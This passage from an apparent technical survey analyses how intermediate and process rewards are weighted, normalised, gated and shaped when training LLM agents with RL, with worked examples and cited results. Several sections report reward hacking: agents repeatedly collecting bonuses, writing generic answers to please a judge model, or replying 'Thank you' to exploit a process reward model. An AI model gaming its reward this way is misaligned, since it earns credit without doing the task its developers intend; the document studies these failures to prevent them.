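| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 15.3% |
| GDPO | 22.5% | 68.5 | 17.2% |
| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.1% | 64.1 | Not reported |

Yang and colleagues credit separate normalisation for DuCA's success, but their comparison supports this only in part. Removing it lowered compliance by 2.6 points and sales by 0.3 points. DuCA's sales lead over GRPO was about 1.6 points, so most of that gain must come from other parts of the method, perhaps the value functions. GDPO, which also normalises separately, produced slightly lower sales than GRPO. All these results come from simulated customers and a language-model judge.

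### The four rollouts under each rule

The table below applies the rules to the four-rollout example, treating each rollout's intermediate total as a single score. The GDPO figures use equal weights and are calculated before the batch step. The HERO figures assume that GRPO is applied afterward, and the PRPO figures use PRPO's final rewards of +1 and −1. The ReNorm figures are rewards, from which PPO would still subtract a baseline.

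| Method | Success (0.2) | Failure (0.6) | Failure (0.5) | Failure (0.3) | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.06 | −1.21 | Single responses: tool calls, mathematics, code |
| PAPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | Single answers, mainly mathematics |
| HERO | 1.73 | −0.47 | −0.55 | −0.71 | Single answers in mathematics |
| PRPO | 0.46 | −0.15 | −0.50 | −1.19 | Single answers in mathematics |
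| ReNorm | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.70 | Search agents |
| DuCA | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch | Simulated sales dialogues |

Only ReNorm and DuCA have results from training agents over several turns, and both used PPO with a value function. Tan and colleagues list the lack of agent experiments as a limitation of PAPO and point out that credit assignment works quite differently in tool use and long-horizon planning.

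## How much weight the intermediate reward gets

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of reward is to fix the intermediate-reward weight, λ, for the whole of training. Papers report λ as a single number, but its effective size also depends on the scale of both rewards and how the algorithm normalises them.

### Nominal and effective weight

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use a method called PROBE-RPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a simulated person, such as a doctor who resists a new hospital protocol. A second, frozen language model plays that person. After each turn, they ask the second model three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation, such as whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. They subtract the probability of "no" from that of "yes" for each question and average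 the results to get a belief score between −1 and 1. The reward for the turn is half the change in that score.

The final reward is 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds between −2 and 2 for the quality of the strategy. PROBE-RPO divides the final reward by the group's standard deviation but only subtracts the mean from the intermediate reward. Treating each rollout's intermediate total as a single score, this amounts to

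$$\frac{F_i-\bar F}{\sigma_F}+\lambda\,(P_i-\bar P)=\frac{1}{\sigma_F}\Big[(F_i-\bar F)+\lambda\,\sigma_F\,(P_i-\bar P)\Big]$$

The effective weight, measured against the raw final reward, is therefore $\lambda\sigma_F$. With λ = 0.5, the spread of the weighted intermediate reward was 4.9% of the final reward's spread before normalisation, but the intermediate reward made up 15.6% of the size of the advantages afterwards. With λ = 1, the corresponding figures were 8.6% and 27.1%. In both cases the second figure is about three times the first, as it would be if $\sigma_F$ were typically about 3.

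With a pass-or-fail final reward, the same procedure would reduce the intermediate reward's share, because the standard deviation of zeros and ones never exceeds 0.5. In a group with one success in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.33, so a λ of 0.5 acts like 0.17. In PROBE-RPO, the same λ acts like 1.5. The effective weight also changes with the success rate during training, even though λ stays fixed.

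The threefold increase can change which outcome the update reinforces more. Leaving the judge's score aside, the reward for full acceptance is 2 higher than for conditional acceptance. Two attempts at one scenario start from the same belief, so their intermediate totals can differ by at most 1. With raw rewards and a λ of 1, an attempt ending in conditional acceptance could therefore never have the higher total. Dividing by 3 shrinks the gap between the outcomes to 0.67, so a large enough difference in intermediate totals could reverse the order.

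PROBE-RPO subtracts the group's average reward per turn from every remaining turn, so longer conversations lose more, and a larger λ also pushes towards shorter ones. Suppose two conversations both gain 0.9 in total, one over three turns and the other over six. The average is 0.2 per turn, so before weighting, the opening turn gets +0.3 in the short conversation and −0.3 in the long one. In testing, conversations averaged 4.9 to 6.5 turns with a positive λ and just over 7 with λ = 0, though quicker agreement would also shorten them.

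### Three weights in PROBE-RPO

Liu and colleagues did one training run at each of three intermediate-reward weights and tested seven checkpoints on 120 new scenarios. The untrained model achieved full acceptance in 5.0% of them.

| λ | Training step | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Mean final belief | Full acceptance when final belief exceeded 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 0.46 | 31.7% |
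| 0 | 80 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 0.67 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8% | 14.2% | 0.56 | 70.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 0.67 | 38.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0.58 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 0.58 | 22.4% |

The middle weight did much better than the others. The comparison at step 60 probably exaggerates its lead over λ = 0, because the run without intermediate rewards gained another 14 points in the next 20 steps. With 120 scenarios, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Each weight was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

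Intermediate rewards revived many dead groups by giving them a non-zero advantage. With λ = 0, 21.0% of the groups of four were dead, and the share rose to about 35% late in training as outcomes became more alike. With λ = 0.5, only 10.3% were dead, and the intermediate reward revived 83% of those. PROBE-RPO doesn't divide this reward by its standard deviation, so it doesn't amplify trivial differences in belief. But the revived groups were only about 9% of all groups in that run, which seems too few to explain most of the improvement.

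Better credit assignment within ordinary groups probably also contributed. In one conversation, a laboratory manager asks a professor to replicate a result before submitting a paper. The first two turns received almost no reward. A later turn that proposed a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees received 0.72, and one that handed the decision back to the professor received 0.24. A final reward alone would have given all these turns the same credit.

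The run with λ = 1 changed the simulated person's beliefs about as much as the best run but led to far fewer full acceptances. The intermediate reward hardly distinguishes full from conditional acceptance, because someone who agrees subject to one condition has already changed their mind almost completely. With λ = 0.5, the weighted totals averaged 0.479 for full acceptance and 0.461 for conditional acceptance. Training on the intermediate reward alone produced the same pattern, with 37.5% conditional and 19.2% full acceptance.

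Liu and colleagues also labelled 5,108 of the agents' messages by the persuasive moves they contained. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance, but had the worst association with the intermediate reward of all 13 moves. Open questions about the person's concerns had the best association with the intermediate reward but no significant association with acceptance. Giving the intermediate reward more weight therefore favours asking questions over settling the details of an agreement.

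Choosing λ by training performance would have selected the wrong run. Full acceptance in training peaked at 58.3% with λ = 1, compared with 52.1% with λ = 0.5. Between steps 60 and 80, the λ = 1 run's acceptance kept rising in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the test scenarios. Training and test differed in several ways, including the maximum conversation length (six turns in training, ten in the test) and the share of high-stakes scenarios (48% in training, 95% in the test). The combined reward would be an even worse guide, because changing λ changes the reward itself. To compare weights, a developer needs separate tasks scored only on final success.

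### Sweeps in SCRIBE and OASES

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) uses a judge model to score each subgoal of a solution from 0 to 3, with a checklist for the skill involved. When the skill is drawing a conclusion from bounds, for instance, the judge deducts a point if the model finds that a whole number is below 44.75 but doesn't conclude that it is at most 44. The process reward is the average of these scores. Jiang and Ferraro trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four different process weights, where the weights on the process reward and the final answer always add up to 1.

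| Benchmark | Untrained model | Process weight 0.1 | Process weight 0.3 | Process weight 0.5 | Process weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool use) | 33.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 36.1% | 29.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.1% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 51.7% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 33.4% |

A weight of 0.3 was best on all three benchmarks, and 0.7 left the model worse than before training. The tool-use peak is narrow, with the score rising by 18 points between 0.1 and 0.3 and falling by 15 by 0.5. At both 0.1 and 0.5, SCRIBE did worse than the 44.6% achieved by a simpler baseline in which the judge scored steps without checklists. Each score is an average of eight runs, but these may be evaluations of the same trained model rather than separate trainings. If so, chance differences between training runs could account for part of the peak.

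The nominal weight is also hard to interpret. A weight of 0.3 on the process and 0.7 on the answer corresponds to λ = 0.43. But if the subgoal scores were added without rescaling, perfect subgoals would earn 0.9, more than the 0.7 for a correct answer.

The best weight stood out much less for search agents. In *OASES*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pause after each search and have the model answer the question using only what it has found so far. They score this provisional answer with F1, the measure they also use for the final answer, and reward the search for the improvement. If the score goes from 0.33 to 0.67 and then to 1, each of the two searches receives a reward of about 0.33 times the weight. They use PPO to train the same model to search and to give these provisional answers.

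On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the best weight for the process reward was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion one. Every positive weight tested beat zero, but the differences are small. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, removing the process reward lowered the 7-billion model's F1 by only 1.1 points, from 59.7 to 58.6. The full method scored 58.1 in the main results, 1.6 points below its score in that comparison, so its score varied more between the two reports than it did when the reward was removed. Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs for the weight sweep, so the two best weights are weak evidence that larger models need less weight.

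An intermediate reward can safely have more weight the more closely it matches the final reward, so OASES should tolerate a wide range of weights. Its rewards for a rollout's searches add up to the weight times the total improvement in the provisional answer. If the last provisional answer is as good as the final one, then among rollouts that start from the same score, the one with the better final answer earns more, whatever the weight. PROBE-RPO's intermediate reward lacks this property because a conditional acceptance can earn as much of it as a full acceptance.

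### Whether a good weight carries over

| Method | Nominal weights tested | Best | Scale of the rewards | Runs behind each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | Raw change in belief, added to a normalised final reward | One |
| SCRIBE | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, with the rest on the answer | 0.3 | Judge's scores of 0 to 3 and a final-answer reward | Average of eight, possibly evaluations |
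| OASES | 0 and several positive values | 0.6 (7B), 0.2 (14B) | F1 for both rewards | No repeats mentioned |

A moderate weight gave the best result in all three sweeps. But each sweep varied a different quantity, so there is little justification for copying 0.3 or 0.5 into another project. Even within OASES, the best value changed with model size.

The intermediate reward's share of the advantage would be easier to compare than λ. In PROBE-RPO, that share was about 16% in the best run and 27% in the run that failed to close. A developer can measure this share in the first few batches and adjust λ accordingly. Whether 16% would suit another task is unknown. It would probably be too low for a very accurate intermediate reward and too high for a misleading one.

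### Why a smaller weight can change little

Changing a reward's weight can also have almost no effect over a wide range. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found this while testing GDPO, their method of normalising rewards separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems, with one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. This creates the same conflict between an easy reward and a hard one that intermediate rewards can create, although the task did not involve an agent and the length reward scores the whole response rather than an intermediate step.

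In the training runs, models quickly learned to write short answers. A smaller model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell and only later recovered. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the share of over-length answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Over-length answers became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25.

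A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that eight of 16 answers are correct and that only one of the 16, a correct one, is too long. After normalisation, that answer's correctness reward is +1 and its length reward is −3.87. The length penalty is so large because a single violation among 16 answers gives a small standard deviation. The update therefore discourages this correct answer unless the length weight is below 0.26. If GRPO adds the two rewards before normalising, the threshold is 0.53. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 reduces the penalty but stays above both thresholds, so the policy still learns to avoid long answers.

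### Gating on success

Gating pays the easier reward only to rollouts that also do well enough on the harder one:

$$P_i^{\text{gated}}=\begin{cases}P_i & \text{if } F_i\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold that the final reward must reach. Without a gate and with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1. With a gate at $t=1$, the wrong answer earns 0, the long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2.

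The gate raised the 7-billion model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. The untrained model scored 55.4%, so training without the gate had made it worse. The share of over-length answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain may come from more room to reason. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is about 1.4 problems. On the four other benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased over-length answers, so the weight had become a usable control.

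The drawback is serious for long agent tasks. If every rollout in a group fails, a gated intermediate reward is zero throughout and the group still provides no training signal. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight, and these are the groups the developer added intermediate rewards to help. If one rollout succeeds, useful turns in the other seven still receive no credit.

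When the final reward is graded, the gate can use a threshold below full success. In the shopping task, a threshold of 0.75 would let an agent that buys a nearly right sneaker keep its intermediate rewards. This helps only if the agent can reach the threshold fairly often, and it again lets some attempts collect intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

### A gate on tool use

Gating worked well in an agent task where success was common. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to decide which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. A correct decision earns 1, and choosing the appropriate tool earns another 0.5, but only if the decision is correct.

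When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the model stopped searching and guessed from what it already knew, which lowered its accuracy. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched excessively, because an appropriate search now earned a reward even if the decision that followed was wrong. The gated reward prevented both problems. A model that picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, so only about 3% of groups of five would contain no correct decision. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which success is rare.

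Doubling the tool weight λ from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference, with the two versions averaging 86.9% and 89.6%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to λ. Normalisation may explain much of this low sensitivity. If every correct decision in a group used the right tool, each correct decision gets a reward of 1 + λ and each wrong one gets 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which also grows in proportion to 1 + λ, so the advantages are the same for any λ. Changing λ affects the advantages only when correct decisions in the same group differ in their tool use.

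### Ranking failures without paying for them

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method that keeps a training signal in groups where every attempt fails. A frozen process reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. PROGRS averages these scores and makes a deduction if they fluctuate sharply between neighbouring steps. It then subtracts the average score of the group's wrong answers from each wrong answer's score, but leaves the scores of correct answers unchanged. Finally, it multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the normal GRPO advantage.

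The table applies gating and PROGRS to four rollouts with intermediate totals of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, using λ = 1. For gating, GRPO normalises the sum of the two rewards.

| | Rollout 1 (0.2) | Rollout 2 (0.6) | Rollout 3 (0.5) | Rollout 4 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating, only rollout 1 succeeds | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| PROGRS, only rollout 1 succeeds | 1.93 | −0.44 | −0.54 | −0.74 |
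| Gating, all four fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PROGRS, all four fail | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

PROGRS ranks the failures in both cases and keeps the success far above them. Like PROBE-RPO, it only subtracts a mean from the process scores, so it doesn't magnify trivial differences. In the experiments, the centred scores of wrong answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so their effective weight was well below the nominal λ.

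A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using PROGRS with eight rollouts per problem scored 74.9% on MATH-500, averaged over ten runs. Training on the final reward alone gave 68.4% with eight rollouts and 69.7% with 16. PROGRS without centring gave 67.8%, lower than both. The process reward model therefore helped only when centring kept wrong answers from receiving a positive score on average. Running that model also takes extra compute, which the comparison by number of rollouts doesn't count.

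Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. This would be correct if they subtracted the same mean from every answer. But they subtract the wrong answers' average process score, 0.56, from those answers alone, which removes a reward for being wrong. That changes what the policy learns, which is probably why the method works. Their own comparison supports this. With four rollouts, subtracting one mean from all answers gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while their method, PROGRS, gave 74.1%. PROGRS was ahead on four of the six benchmarks, and the other two, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, are small competition sets with large variation between runs.

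## How intermediate rewards trap training in a local optimum

A policy is at a local optimum when no small change to it raises the expected reward, but a very different policy would earn more. Intermediate rewards can create a local optimum even when the policy the developer wants earns the highest combined reward.

### Two strategies

Suppose an agent can follow one of two strategies. Strategy A collects 0.6 in intermediate reward per rollout and never completes the task. Strategy B collects only 0.2, but it completes the task in 5% of rollouts now and would do so in 90% once practised. If success earns 1, the expected rewards are

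$$R_A = 0.6\lambda, \qquad R_B = 0.2\lambda + q$$

where $q$ is B's current success rate. B earns more than A once $q$ exceeds $0.4\lambda$.

| λ | A | B at 5% success | B at 90% success | Success rate at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 1.30 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.50 | Never |

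If λ is below 0.125, B earns more combined reward than A from the start. If λ is above 2.25, A earns more than even a fully practised B, so maximising the combined reward leads to the wrong strategy. Between these values, B earns more once fully practised, but the first updates move the model towards A.

Suppose λ = 1 and a group has eight rollouts, four following each strategy. In 81% of such groups, every attempt at B fails, and GRPO gives each A rollout an advantage of +1 and each B rollout −1. If the developer adds the rewards before normalising, these advantages are the same for any positive λ. In another 17% of groups, one attempt at B succeeds and gets +2.14, while the three failed attempts get −1.03 each and the A rollouts get +0.24 each. The advantages of the four B rollouts sum to −0.95, so the update makes the choice of B less likely even though B produced the only success. The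 update makes B more likely only if at least two of the four attempts succeed, which happens in 1.4% of groups.

B could still win if it improved quickly enough, but it improves only when the agent tries it. If the agent chooses B with probability $x$, the expected reward and its slopes are

$$J = (1-x)\,0.6\lambda + x\,(0.2\lambda + q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = q - 0.4\lambda, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = x$$

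The first slope is negative until B earns more reward than A, so until then training lowers $x$. The second slope is $x$ itself, so the less often the policy chooses B, the less the reward rises when it gets better at B. When $x$ is close to zero, choosing B slightly more often lowers the reward, and getting slightly better at B barely changes it.

| Share of rollouts that try B | Groups of eight with an attempt at B | Groups of eight with a success |
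|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.4% |

In theory, training can eventually escape the trap. Suppose one parameter sets the choice of strategy and another sets B's success rate, each through a logistic function. If training follows the exact gradient from an even choice with λ = 1, B's share falls to about 0.6% before its success rate reaches 40%. Reaching that rate takes nearly 30 times as long as with the final reward alone. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and when B's share is 0.6%, 95% of groups of eight attempts contain no attempt at B.

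### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

A useless strategy can earn a high intermediate reward by collecting the same bonus many times. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost no reward on the other half.

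The sneaker task allows the same trick. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 each time it opens the page of a fitting shoe, and the shop allows 30 turns. Buying the shoe ends the rollout, so the agent can collect more bonuses by not buying. If it finds the shoe at turn 12, it can open the page at turn 13, go back, and reopen it every second turn until turn 29. It earns 1.8 from the nine openings and 0.2 from the successful search, for a total of 2.0, while the agent that bought the shoe at turn 20 earned 1.6.

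Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this fault "reward flooding" in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model, Claude Haiku, write intermediate rewards for small agents that solve grid puzzles and are not themselves language models. Flooding and misreading the environment's interface were the two recurring faults in the generated rewards. In a puzzle that requires crossing a gap in lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without intermediate rewards and 38.2% with the generated ones, averaged over ten seeds. But in a larger puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with the final reward alone and 97.6% with a generated reward that the language model had revised after short trial runs.

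As a rule of thumb, Wang and colleagues treat an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% as a warning sign of flooding, though this sometimes raises false alarms. Giving each bonus only once per rollout limits the damage, but it can still change which rollouts score higher. For example, Strategy A could get its 0.6 from three different bonuses of 0.2.

### A score that disagrees with the goal

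A learned score can mislead training even if the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on earlier rollouts to give each step a score between −1 and 1, so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward. It then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with GRPO, using only these learned scores. The average learned reward rose throughout the run, but the success rate rose at first and then fell.

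In that run, GRPO used the sum of the step scores as a single reward for the whole rollout, so the decline can't have come from dividing credit badly between turns. More likely, the agent found behaviour that the reward model overrated, perhaps because that behaviour was rare in the rollouts used to fit the model. The run is an extreme case because it had no final reward to correct the score. Still, it shows that early improvement in the success rate is weak evidence that an intermediate reward is safe to use for a whole run.

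Judge models have the same weakness. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on image-based tasks such as pushing boxes, navigating a simulated home and manipulating objects. At each turn the agent describes the current state and predicts the next one, and a language model compares both with the true state. The agents learned to write generic answers that earned the judge's reward without describing the particular scene. Even so, the judge's reward did not ruin training. A 3-billion-parameter agent that wrote descriptions and predictions averaged 0.76 across five tasks without the judge's reward, and 0.82 with both that reward and a method for computing advantages by turn.

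A score can also be accurate at every step and still favour the wrong actions. In the film-director example, the first search raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.03, but it made the decisive second search possible. An agent rewarded only for the immediate gain would prefer any search that raised the probability by 0.04.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that, in every situation, the actions that maximise the total intermediate reward must be among those that maximise the final reward. They tested this in a small game where an agent has to identify a hidden target and the best policy can be calculated exactly. At each turn, the agent either pays for a noisy clue or gives its answer.

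Models trained on the final reward came close to the best policy, while those trained on the immediate progress of each turn came closest to a rule that looks only one step ahead. Wu and colleagues then also credited each turn with later progress, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1 for each turn of delay. The learned behaviour switched from the one-step rule to the best policy at a discount between 0.5 and 0.7. In the situations they tested, the last conflicts with the final reward disappeared at a discount between 0.90 and 0.95. They found the same contrast between immediate and final rewards in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that received the game's information in ordinary sentences.

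### Summing step scores

Crediting a step with later rewards makes training less short-sighted, but it causes two problems when the rewards are quality scores. A few high scores can outweigh an error, and a long answer can accumulate a higher total than a short one.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training on mathematics. A model answers a question in nine steps, using the first three to set up the problem and the other six to try to solve it. A process reward model gives negative scores to the fifth step and the last three, which contain errors. The table compares the usual return-to-go with two versions of the paper's alternative, PURE, before any baseline is subtracted.

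| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE, exact minimum | PURE, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

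When step scores are summed, the update makes the three opening steps much more likely and every step of the attempted solution less likely, including the correct fourth and sixth. The policy learns to write introductions and stop. PURE instead values the answer by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its value, and later steps get zero. The values therefore stay within the range of the scores however long the answer is.

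In practice PURE uses a softened minimum. It multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then sums as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ brings the result close to the exact minimum. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$, and the training runs used $T = 0.1$.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. When they summed the process scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. Adding the final reward for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With PURE, the model averaged 49.3% when trained on process scores alone and 53.3% when a tenth of the problems also had a final reward. Training on only the final reward, for every problem, gave 48.3% and took about three times as many steps as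 PURE to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Most of PURE's 5-point lead comes from AMC 2023, a small competition set where it scored 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for final rewards alone. On the other four benchmarks, PURE averaged 46.0% and final rewards alone averaged 45.3%.

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not end it. In the runs trained on process scores alone, the policy eventually began to answer with "Thank you" or nothing at all, in one case at training step 270. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless first step a high score even when nothing follows. Under the minimum rule, an answer with no mathematics also has no bad step to lower its score. Adding final rewards for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

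The choice of baseline caused another failure. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward from each step, answers with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to write everything as a single step. PROBE-RPO's baseline penalises longer conversations in the same way. PRPO's developers attribute their model's collapse into short fragments to small penalties adding up.

The minimum rule suits mathematical proofs, where a single error can invalidate the whole answer. It fits agent tasks less well, because a good agent often makes a failed attempt and then recovers. If a judge gives the search for the hard-soled boot a low score, PURE would assign that score to the entire rollout up to that point and nothing to the better search that followed.

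### Lost exploration

The final reward alone can also trap training. Suppose a third strategy, C, succeeds 30% of the time and can never exceed 40%. Even without an intermediate reward, C beats B's initial 5%, so the first updates favour C and the policy stops using B before training can improve it.

Liu and colleagues looked for this narrowing by counting how often agents visited the same states within a fixed window of training. They compared GRPO using final rewards with RSPO, which finds additional rollouts with a second policy trained on intermediate rewards.

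| Training step | Identical states, GRPO on final rewards | Identical states, RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,011 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,084 | 889 |
| 145 | 1,167 | 623 |

Under GRPO, the agent returned to the same states more and more often, while RSPO's agent visited a wider range of states. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was stuck in a limited range of behaviour. The counts alone do not prove this, since an agent that has found a good route will also repeat it. But RSPO also succeeded more often, so GRPO's agent probably missed better routes in at least some of the cases where it repeated itself. Intermediate rewards can therefore trap a policy if they draw it away from the successful strategy, or help it escape if they draw it towards that strategy.

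### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. A developer first assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to success. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

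where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the return. Number the states so that $s_k$ comes before turn $k$ and $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last turn. The discounted sum of these rewards over a rollout is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{k-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_1)$, whatever the agent did. The same calculation from turn $k$ onwards gives $-\Phi(s_k)$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so it cannot change which action is best.

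In the sneaker task, suppose the potential is 0.1 at the start, 0.3 when a fitting shoe is among the search results, 0.7 when its page is open, and 0 once the rollout has ended. With $\gamma = 1$, three different rollouts get the following rewards:

| Rollout | Intermediate rewards | Intermediate total | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the shoe, opens its page, buys it | +0.2, +0.4, −0.7 | −0.1 | 1 |
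| Finds the shoe, then opens and closes its page until time runs out with the page open | +0.2, +0.4, −0.4, +0.4, …, −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Never finds a fitting shoe | 0, 0, …, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Opening and closing the page now earns no net reward, because closing it subtracts what opening it added. A bicycle agent rewarded this way would lose on one half of the circle what it had earned on the other. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults in shaped rewards to rewards that do not have this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward will make a worse policy score highest in some environments.

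For rollouts of finite length, Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, require only that the potential be zero at the end. Without the final deduction of 0.7, the agent that opened and closed the page until time ran out would finish with an intermediate total of +0.6 and no purchase, the same result as strategy A.

Discounting can also break the cancellation. If a developer uses $\gamma = 0.95$ in the formula for $F$ but adds up the rewards without a discount, the total becomes

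$$-\Phi(s_1) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=2}^{T}\Phi(s_k)$$

An agent that has the right page open at the start of ten turns, with a potential of 0.7 each time, loses 0.35 in total for staying in a promising state.

### Cancellation in GRPO

All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same task, so with correct shaping each rollout's intermediate rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, which doesn't affect the standard deviation. When GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage, the advantages are therefore identical to those from the final reward alone. If every rollout in a group gets the same final reward, the advantages are still all zero, however informative the potential is.

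Shaping also cancels when GiGPO compares turns that start from the same state, because each return-to-go contains the same $-\Phi(s_k)$ and subtracting their mean removes it. Shaping can change training only if the algorithm compares turns that start from different states, or if it gives a turn credit for the immediate change in potential without the full correction that comes later.

Many recent methods reward changes in a score but keep the score's final value in the total reward. The totals then differ between rollouts and do not cancel out when rollouts in a group are compared. IGPO's information gains add up to the final probability of the right answer minus the initial one. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) rewards a search agent for each change in how useful its collected evidence is to a second model that writes the answer, and these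 rewards add up to the total improvement. Such a method amounts to a graded final reward unless the algorithm also gives different turns different advantages.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, keep the final potential deliberately. Each of their 1,170 computer tasks comes with a hidden record of the correct result of every stage, so a program can score the agent's files after each turn. The score, between 0 and 1, serves as the potential and starts at zero. The changes add up to the potential of the final files, and the reward for a rollout is

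$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_{\text{final}})$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits correct work and 0 otherwise.

In one group of eight rollouts on a data-warehouse task, two agents submitted incomplete work, five reached the limit on text length, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. All eight would have received a final reward of zero. Adding the potential made their rewards differ, so GRPO could rank them. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues check that 14 attempts to game the score all earn zero and that partly correct work scores strictly between 0 and 1.

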